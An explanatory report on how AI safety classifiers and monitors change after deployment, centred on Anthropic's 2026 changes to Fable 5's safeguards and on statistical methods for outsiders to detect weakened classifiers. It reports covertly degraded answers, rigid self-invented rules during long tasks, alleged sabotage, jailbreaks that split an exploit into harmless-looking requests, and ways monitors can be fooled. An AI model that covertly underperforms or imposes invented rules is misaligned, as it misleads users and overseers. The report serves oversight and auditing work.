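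Protection can also depend on where people use the model, such as the developer's own app or a cloud partner's platform. A partner may run different software or store data under different rules, and a developer may launch on a new platform before all its safeguards work there. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its real-time classifiers were consistent across partners' platforms, but that offline monitoring and the response to new jailbreaks had "some technical implementation differences". Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform, with its own default safety settings. Microsoft's *Content filtering* states that these settings apply to every model in the service except Whisper, which transcribes speech. The same prompt may therefore get an answer in one app and a refusal in another, and test results from one platform apply to another only if the configuration is the same.

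Exemptions let a developer keep strict rules for the public without blocking professionals' work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers of access with less blocking for vetted security professionals. Those without such access may find that the classifiers interrupt work such as malware analysis. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier, and Anthropic involves the US government when it reviews organisations for the Specialized Access tier. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service, and the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can be a serious obstacle for some researchers.

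When a developer grants more exemptions, most people notice no change, and tests of the default system are still accurate for them. But those tests don't cover what exempt users can do. Assessing how much dangerous help the developer's models provide overall also requires knowing how many users are exempt, which blocks still apply to them, and how carefully the developer vets them.

### What happens after a flag

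A developer can let more harmful content through without changing a classifier's accuracy, by changing what happens after the classifier flags something. For example, Azure customers can ask Microsoft for a filter that labels harmful content without blocking it, though they need special approval, according to an answer on Microsoft's Q&A site. The filter's recall would stay the same, but the labelled answers would reach the customer's software, which might ignore the label. Earlier tests of what attackers can obtain would therefore no longer apply, even though earlier tests of detection would.

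Sending flagged requests to another model frustrates honest users less than refusing them, but it makes the safeguard depend on how capable that fallback model is. Upgrading the fallback model may give flagged users better answers even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic made such an upgrade when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for Fable 5's biology requests. After an upgrade, tests with the old fallback model no longer establish how much help flagged users can get.

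Users can react to a flag only if they know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against some work on developing AI models, then apologised and made them visible. Making a flag visible helps people whose harmless work it affects, but it also gives attackers feedback, so earlier estimates of how long they would need to get past the safeguard may no longer hold.

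When the system stops an answer also matters. Sharma and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, and their system blocked 96.7% of them when it could judge complete answers. The team then checked what users would have seen before the output classifier cut each answer off. In 117 cases the visible part was already harmful, so the system stopped about 95.5% of attempts in time.

A developer can hold back text until the classifier has checked it, which makes the product slower, or check larger pieces at a time, which may let more harmful text appear before it is checked. Tests on complete answers would show the same recall in either case.

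### When the classifier is down

The developer also has to choose what happens when a classifier stops working. The system can return an error until the classifier is back, which interrupts the service for everyone, or it can let the model answer unguarded, which users won't notice. If the system does the latter and the classifier is down 0.1% of the time, the model runs unguarded for nearly nine hours a year. An attacker could exploit this by repeating a forbidden request until it gets through.

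In a footnote to its safeguards report for Opus 4, Anthropic said it would treat a period when the output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions as worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected periods without working classifiers to be rare.

Microsoft advises software developers to check each response for an error from its content filter, which implies that an answer can arrive even when the filter has failed. Tests on a working system don't cover that case, so the developer would need to switch the filter off and see whether the model still answers.

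### Offline monitoring

Offline monitoring doesn't delay the user's answer, so a developer can use larger and slower classifiers for it. It can reveal jailbreaks that the real-time system missed and help the developer find false positives. The developer may have good reason to reduce this monitoring, since it requires storing conversations that customers may want to keep private.

Anthropic can make exceptions to its data retention rule even for users who face fewer blocks. It normally requires participants in its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations with an earlier retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can join without doing so. The programme also normally requires Anthropic's staff to review automated safety flags, which they cannot yet do on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which AWS offers other companies' models.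 Anthropic therefore offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations that already have a data retention exemption.

If a developer stops monitoring, ordinary users won't notice unless they would otherwise have lost their accounts. Tests of real-time blocking remain valid, but estimates of how quickly the developer finds and fixes a new jailbreak are no longer valid. A short public demo is unlikely to reveal much about monitoring.

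### The guarded model

Developers replace their models every few months but may keep the same classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and they argue that the change of model made little difference because the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the classifier. This is plausible for a classifier that only reads text. A probe, however, takes measurements inside one particular model, so a developer has to retrain and retest it for the next one.

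As with the move to Opus 4, each missed attack may be more dangerous when the new model is more capable. Jailbreaks that scramble text make the model less accurate. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one such attack reduced Opus 4's score on a science exam from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. A more capable model may lose less accuracy, so attackers who exploit the same gap in the classifier could get more useful answers.

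A developer may test its deployed classifiers with a different model from the one it deploys. For the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions and reported that its classifiers blocked 99.7% of the resulting 10,000 examples. The answers in that test came from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result doesn't show how much help an attacker could get from Opus 4 in the 0.3% of cases the classifiers didn't block.

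## What did Anthropic disclose when it changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026?

Anthropic announced the main changes it made to Claude Fable 5's safeguards between June and September 2026, and it usually made clear whether users should expect more or less blocking. Most of its published figures describe how often the safeguards interrupted people. It published much less about how much harmful content got through before and after each change. In one case, for about two days in June, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling the users who made them.

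| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users | Main figure published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad classifiers | More blocking than on earlier models | No fallback in over 95% of sessions |
| 9 June | Hidden limit on AI development work | Weaker answers without notice | About 0.03% of traffic affected |
| 10–11 June | The hidden limit becomes a visible fallback | A notice, but probably more false positives | None |
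| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More blocking | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Rewritten biology classifier | Less blocking | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with looser cyber rules | Less blocking | About 60% fewer cyber false positives |

### A deliberately strict launch

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's biology classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons on earlier models, but on Fable 5 they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and that it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible.

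In a shorter description of the launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. If every session had a 5% chance of a fallback, someone with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. But the fallbacks must have been concentrated among people who asked about health, biology or security, so the average doesn't show how often those people encountered them.

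Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after launch, the system switched to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between without announcing it, but one question asked twice isn't enough to establish that.

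Anthropic published more about how well the classifiers resisted attack. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But Anthropic also reported that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

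The launch post includes a chart of cyber tests in which the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. This is the closest the post comes to reporting recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifiers catch. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests, so the result covers only undisguised requests. The post has no comparable result for biology, where the classifiers were broadest.

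### A limit that users couldn't see

Anthropic described another safeguard only in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. When a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building training infrastructure or designing AI chips, Anthropic limited how well Fable 5 answered. The system didn't refuse or switch to another model, and it didn't notify the user.

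Anthropic listed three methods for reducing the quality of the model's answers. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors change the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small part of the model through extra training. With any of these, the user gets an answer that may look normal but is worse than the model could have given.

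Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. In another part of the system card, reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic wrote that it was concerned about accelerating AI development overall, though it was unsure how severe the risks were. It also noted that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would keep Claude from helping those most willing to break that rule.

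Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the affected share could have been large. If they made up 0.1% of customers, sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limit would have affected 30% of their traffic (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Organisations that build AI models probably send more than average, which would lower that share. In the passage, Anthropic didn't estimate how much worse the answers would be, or how often the limit would affect people who weren't building a competing model.

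Anthropic left the limit out of its launch post, although it promised there to discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn. It also wrote that in the 95% of sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Sessions with deliberately weakened answers had no fallback, so they could have been part of that 95%.

The reaction was fierce, even among people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman (2026) collected some of it in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for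 its own frontier research while sabotaging others trying to do the same.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

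This argument has some merit, because attackers can use the notices as feedback and reword a request until no notice appears. A classifier that also catches the rewordings will probably flag more harmless requests.

The critics replied that the harm falls on honest users. According to Understanding AI, they feared academic researchers could no longer test the model properly, since some of its scores might be artificially low. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is itself misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what its user wants.

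The critics seem to have the better case on this safeguard. A student with a single project had almost no chance of noticing that Fable 5's help was poor, while a company that trains frontier models had a fair chance, because it constantly measures its results and could have read in the system card what to look for. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

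An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined these classifiers. Neither that statement nor the one Willison reproduced included an estimate of how much traffic the visible version affected. The earlier 0.03% figure applied to the narrow hidden version.

Even after the reversal, users of some products could easily miss a fallback to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Independent testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with answers that the older model had written. The API instead refused flagged requests unless the tester had enabled a fallback.

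The hidden limit withheld help instead of letting more harmful content through, so it was not a quiet weakening in the sense used here. Anthropic had also disclosed it, though where few of the affected people would look. The outcry may discourage other developers from disclosing as much. One contributor to the LessWrong page *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) worried that the reception might lead Anthropic to switch to sabotage it doesn't disclose at all.

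### A suspension and a stricter cyber classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Given their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

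Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that it had trained to stop this behaviour. It reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic therefore disclosed that the safeguard had become stricter and why, but not how many more harmless requests it would flag.

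The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Like Anthropic's 2025 results on old red-team prompts, it provides little evidence about new attacks. Anthropic also didn't publish how many attempts the figure was based on or how much the testers varied the prompts.

Anthropic argued that the original bypass had been minor. When it gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This evidence is relevant because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak if an unguarded or weaker model would do the same work. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while it was trying to get its best models back on the market, and the same result published by an outside tester would be more convincing.

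The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic didn't report success rates, hours of testing or test conditions. With access to both versions, CAISI could have established whether the safeguards became stronger and by how much, but Anthropic's summary doesn't include a comparison.

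The praise for the earlier safeguards is also hard to reconcile with the government's decision to restrict the model after someone got past them. Perhaps CAISI came to agree with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, or the government acted before CAISI finished its tests. Either way, Anthropic's one sentence about CAISI is weak evidence that the July classifier was an improvement.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that government testers can examine them. It also promised the testers early access to the safeguards of any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. These promises cover a new frontier model and a classifier that Anthropic builds after a jailbreak, but they may not cover a later decision to loosen an existing model's classifier.

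### Fewer biology fallbacks

Five weeks later, on 7 August, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, by about 85% in its tests. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts, and had then retrained the classifier on new data. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a rewrite rather than a removal.

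Anthropic listed the topics the change affected in enough detail for most readers to tell whether it applied to them. Fable 5 would now answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. It would still pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use it for much of their work.

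The 85% figure is harder to interpret because it combines all of Anthropic's product surfaces, and Anthropic gave only this combined figure in the main text of the announcement. If people in the chat app mostly ask about their health and companies on the API mostly ask about research, fallbacks may have dropped by much more than 85% in the app and by much less on the API. A biotechnology company therefore could not assume that its own interruptions would fall by 85%.

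Anthropic also presented the change as a reduction in false positives, but the 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, and some of those that disappeared may have been on requests the classifier was right to stop. On this point, Anthropic wrote only that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. It gave no recall figure for either classifier, and "generally" could mean 99% of such requests or 85%. False positives can fall whether a safeguard gets stronger or weaker, so the announcement doesn't show which happened.

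A diagram in the announcement shows the classifier's boundary moving into the safety margin of probably harmless requests without reaching dual-use or harmful content. The diagram clearly shows what Anthropic intended, but it has no data. The missing recall figure matters more than it would for a weaker model because, according to the same announcement, Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biology that they couldn't find anywhere else.

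### Fable 5.1 and looser cyber rules

Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep reducing interruptions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. Axios' article, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), covered the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September and reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

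Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the new model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks announced in September is therefore probably the August change again, measured against the original launch. A reader who took the two announcements as separate cuts would wrongly conclude that these fallbacks had fallen by about 98%.

News outlets also described the cyber figure in two ways. Axios wrote about interventions per session, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described a 60% reduction in false positives. These are different measures because some interventions are justified and so are not false positives.

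Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. In its June announcement about restoring Fable 5, Anthropic had listed searching for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous tasks that its classifiers block. Fable 5.1 allows anyone to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

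The new rule allows at least some of what caused the suspension in June. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a classifier to stop this. Two months later, Anthropic permitted it in source code. When the security company Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 with an automated system, the model identified vulnerabilities in code files and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic notes that its current policy allows both. This may well be the right decision, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities in June. But the rules behind the 99% figure from July have since changed.

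The system card includes a recall measurement. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, meaning their score is practically at the test's maximum. The test covers the activities that Anthropic's current rules define as harmful, so it presumably leaves out the search for vulnerabilities in source code. A perfect score under the new rules therefore doesn't show how many requests now get through that the old rules would have stopped.

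Anthropic also compared the old and new models on the same attacks. It gave an AI attacker up to 400 calls to a guarded model to carry out a cyberattack, such as encrypting a victim's files or copying out data. The attacker could see when the safeguards blocked it and could rewind the conversation to try another approach. An automated test checked whether the attack worked. Anthropic ran the evaluation eight times for each model, after adding seven tasks and removing two, and found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

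This test is the closest thing Anthropic published to a direct measure of whether the changes weakened the safeguard. The result suggests that Anthropic loosened the rules without making the safeguard much easier to beat on serious attacks. However, the test used a single automated attacker, which may miss approaches that a patient person would find. In describing the test, Anthropic also didn't say whether it used Fable 5's June cyber classifier or the stricter one from July.

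Human red teamers at Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities and reported 11 possible breaks of the classifiers. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers got around the classifiers by splitting the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without ever showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

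Anthropic doesn't count these four as classifier failures because its policy allows each individual request. It expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, but it reports no test of this. In June, it tested a similar claim by running the weaker models. If the expectation is wrong, an attacker could gain something from Fable 5.1 that the recall test would not detect.

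Fable 5.1 still blocked more harmless defensive work than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. In the system card, Anthropic measures the reduction in false positives against Fable 5 "at launch". Fable 5's cyber classifier became stricter in July, so people who used the model in August may have noticed a different drop from the one Anthropic measured.

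Despite these gaps, the September notice was the most informative of the year. Anthropic stated which activity it now allowed and which it still blocked, and it published a recall test and a comparison with the old model. Customers could learn from the system card that the cyber rules had become looser, but those who saw only the 60% figure could easily have thought that the classifier had just become more accurate.

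### Monitoring after the answer

Anthropic also changed how it looks for misuse after a model has answered. In Fable 5's launch post, it announced that business customers using Fable 5, Mythos 5 or future models of similar or greater capability would now have to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time a staff member looked at the data.

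In October, Anthropic published details of a monitor called self-assessment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude rates each conversation's safety right after writing an answer. The rating can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the rating, and it doesn't block anything. The monitor had been running on a large share of Claude's traffic since June, about four months before Anthropic published these details.

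On Fable 5, the monitor identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss. If the expensive classifier caught a hypothetical 80% of harmful conversations, the monitor would catch about 62% of all harmful conversations, plus any it found that the expensive classifier missed.

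At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, so someone or something has to sort through the flags before they are useful. The method may also have a more basic weakness, because a prompt that tricks Claude into giving a harmful answer might also trick it into rating the conversation as safe. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor can miss misuse, especially by people trying to get around its safeguards.

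In late November, Anthropic opened a public test of a system for companies that don't want Anthropic to keep their data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, and automated software looks for patterns of misuse across many requests. If the software finds one, it creates a case file for the customer's security team that leaves out the prompts and answers.

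This is an improvement for companies whose data Anthropic never kept, because the older safeguards examined each of their requests separately and could miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. But Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations behind a flag, as they could under the 30-day rule. That seems acceptable if an employee or a runaway AI agent is misusing the model, since the customer will want to stop it, but less so if the customer is the attacker. Help Net Security's account includes no figures on how much misuse the system detects.

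### The November dispute

In November, some users accused Anthropic of secretly limiting Claude again. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. The Romanian news site Playtech.ro gave details in *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, based on TechCrunch's reporting. Entrepreneur Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models sabotaged AI research at every stage, then called it a mistake when he confronted them. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage that keeps such tasks away from Claude. Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating service Keeper.AI, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to his software that overrode users' preferences about skin colour.

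Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed excessive caution, saying that the model can start rigidly following rules it has invented during long tasks and that Anthropic sees the same problem in its own projects. He acknowledged June's hidden limit and called it a mistake that the company had quickly corrected.

Nothing in these accounts proves sabotage. Some of the accusers relied on what Claude told them when they complained. The software entrepreneur Drew Breunig pointed out that this isn't evidence, because a chatbot may apologise even for a justified decision. But Anthropic had used a hidden limit in June, which made the accusation easier to believe and the company's denial harder to check, since outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate failure from an ordinary one.

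Anthropic also acknowledged that it had trained a later version, Fable 5.2, to be less capable at some tasks that could speed up AI development. It states in the model's documentation that this limit doesn't affect ordinary programming. The company considers making a model less capable at certain tasks different from secretly damaging a customer's project.

That distinction is reasonable. In June, the system picked out requests and gave them worse answers than the same model could have produced. With Fable 5.2, the model itself is less capable, so no classifier has to single anyone out. But no notice can appear when the limit takes effect, either. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or reached a limit Anthropic had trained into it. In its June apology, Anthropic told users they should have visibility into its safeguards and the reasons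 for them. For a limit built in through training, it can keep that promise only by documenting which tasks became worse and by how much.

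## Can outsiders detect a weakened classifier by querying it?

Outsiders can often detect that a safeguard now treats the same requests differently, sometimes with only a few hundred prompts. They can seldom show that it misses more harmful requests than before, because most of them can't send harmful requests without breaking the developer's rules. Anthropic published little about recall, the share of harmful requests caught, when it changed Fable 5's safeguards, and a customer who tried to measure it would have faced the same restriction.

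### A monitoring protocol

The basic tool is a probe set, a fixed collection of prompts that a tester sends repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a public monitor that works this way. It uses 3,121 texts from Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, from gun policy to topics that Chinese websites censor. Every two weeks, it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the texts, and also sends them to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that other companies can call directly.

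A tester could monitor a safety classifier in much the same way:

1. Write prompts on topics within the classifier's scope, include some that it currently blocks, and keep the wording fixed from then on.
2. Select the prompts in a trial run, then send them all again to get a baseline.
3. Record the exact model name, surface, account type, date and settings for every request, and keep the full response. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a similar record for companies that build on other firms' models.
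4. Send each prompt several times, always in a new conversation.
5. Log whether the classifier blocked the request, the system fell back to another model, the model itself refused, the model answered, or the request failed for a technical reason.
6. Choose the dates and the statistical test in advance, then repeat the run and compare the periods.

The probe set needs some prompts that the classifier currently blocks, because a prompt that already gets an answer can't show that the classifier was loosened. In AI Watchman, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The texts fall into 52 categories of about 60 each, so a typical category has one or two refusals per round. Their disappearance could be chance, while a jump to ten would probably mean that something had changed. AI Watchman did detect increases in August 2025, when GPT-4.1 began refusing many more texts about Israel, and in early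 September, when GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change, and Dai and colleagues treat both as leads for further investigation.

Selecting prompts that were blocked in a trial run can also mislead the tester. Suppose the system blocks a borderline prompt half the time, and the tester keeps it because the system blocked it in the trial run. The prompt then has a 50% chance of getting an answer in the next run, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. The fresh baseline run removes this bias.

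Logging classifier blocks separately from the model's own refusals matters because refusals reduce the number of harmful answers the classifier can block. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful prompts and an output classifier blocks 90 of the answers. The developer then trains the model to refuse half of the prompts and leaves the classifier alone. The classifier now checks only 50 harmful answers and blocks 45, which is still 90%. Its blocks have halved, but so has the number of harmful answers that reach the user, from ten to five. A tester who counted only blocks would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been weakened. Adding refusals to blocks gives a rise from 90 to 95, which a tester might wrongly credit to the classifier.

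Even with a careful log, a tester can't always tell why content wasn't blocked. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to the refusals credited to them, distinguishes content a classifier checked and passed from content it never received. The researchers could tell these apart for two classifiers they ran themselves, but they don't claim they could for an outside service they can't inspect.

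### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a system blocks 413 of 435 harmful prompts in March and 392 of another 435 in June. The block rate has fallen from about 95% to 90%, but chance alone could produce some difference. The two-proportion test divides the difference by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observed block rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of prompts in each period. If the true rate hasn't changed, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, which is what 5% significance usually means. In this example z is about 2.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

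Before starting, the tester can estimate how many prompts are necessary. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size if that change has really happened. For 5% significance and 80% power, the formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the true rates that the tester wants to be able to tell apart.

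| True change in block rate | Prompts needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 95% to 90% | about 435 |
| From 95% to 94% | about 8,200 |
| From 99.7% to 99.4% | about 7,800 |

A fall in the block rate from 99.7% to 99.4% doubles the share of harmful requests that get through, from 0.3% to 0.6%. Detecting such a change takes thousands of prompts, so outsiders can't easily check developers who advertise very high block rates.

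The prompts also have to be independent. Sending 87 prompts five times each gives 435 responses, but if a prompt nearly always gets the same result, the repeats add little information. Five rewordings of one jailbreak have the same problem. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much a prompt's outcome varies when nothing has changed.

### Comparing the same prompts

A tester can get more out of a small probe set by sending identical prompts in both periods and looking at which outcomes changed. In this invented example with 300 prompts, the block rate again falls from 95% to 90%:

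| | Blocked in June | Let through in June |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in March | 267 | 18 |
| Let through in March | 3 | 12 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the 21 prompts whose outcome changed between runs, because the other 279 give no information about the direction of change. If the safeguard hadn't changed, about half of the 21 should have moved in each direction. Instead, 18 moved one way and 3 the other, which gives z = (18 − 3) / √(18 + 3), or about 3.3. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give only 2.3.

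If prompts switch in these proportions, about 220 are enough for 80% power, compared with 435 in each period without pairing. If every switch is from blocked to let through, about 155 are enough. The gain depends on most prompts getting the same result in both periods, and it disappears if the results are unrelated.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed AI systems, proposes tracking the share of identical requests whose outcome differs between two versions. In the example, that share is 21 out of 300, or 7%. Some changes may be improvements, so the share alone isn't evidence of failure, but the changed responses give the tester a short list to read. This measure misses cases in which the model answers both times but gives more dangerous detail the second time.

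### Repeated checks and clean results

A tester who checks every month will eventually get a false alarm. With 12 independent comparisons at 5% significance, the chance of at least one is 46%, even if the classifier doesn't change all year. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each monthly result has to be significant at about the 0.4% level. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% in a given month then takes about 760 unpaired prompts per period instead of 435.

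This correction wastes evidence when a change persists, because several months of weak results may together be convincing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which the tester updates a running score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a set limit. The method is designed to detect a lasting shift quickly with few false alarms.

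The timing of audits also matters. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates audits of a company's content moderation as its compliance drifts. Audits at random times within a schedule detected the drift after 1.3 rounds on average, compared with 2.0 rounds for audits at regular intervals.

A run without any misses can be falsely reassuring. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching 300 in a row. When a test finds no misses, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, at roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. That limit is about 1% after 300 trials, and a tester needs about 1,000 trials without a miss to support a claim that the classifier misses no more than 0.3%.

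A classifier can also get much worse between two test runs that both find no misses. If its miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a second run of 300 prompts still has a 22% chance of finding no misses.

### What harmless prompts can show

These calculations work for any prompts, but only harmful prompts can measure recall directly, and few outsiders can send them. The developer may ban an account that sends them. OpenAI normally could, but it made an exception for UK AISI. A successful test may also produce dangerous instructions, and judging whether they would work takes expertise. Public collections of harmful requests exist, but developers can train their classifiers on them.

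Most outsiders therefore have to use harmless prompts close to the boundary of what the classifier blocks. For a biology classifier, these might be questions about how vaccines work or why some toxins survive cooking. They are much more sensitive than everyday questions. In the earlier bell-curve example, ordinary harmless requests scored 0 on average and harmful ones scored 3. Suppose near-boundary prompts score 2 on average, before and after any retraining:

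| Share that the classifier blocks | Original system | Higher threshold, same classifier | Higher threshold, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless near-boundary requests | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful requests | 75% | 46% | 82% |

The tester could detect the fall from 37% to 14% with fewer than 60 near-boundary prompts per period. Detecting the fall from 1% to 0.1% with ordinary requests would take about 1,060. But the near-boundary result is the same whether recall has dropped to 46% or risen to 82%, so the tester knows that the system has changed but not whether it became weaker.

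A steady block rate on harmless prompts doesn't prove that recall is steady. If a developer dropped a defence against ciphers, for example, the classifier would still treat plainly worded questions as before. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight (downloadable) models, concludes that testers need to measure unnecessary refusals and harmful answers together. It also found that counts of harmful answers depended strongly on who or what judged the borderline ones. Even testers with permission to send harmful prompts should therefore use the same grading method in both periods, or regrade the old answers.

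### The Perspective classifier

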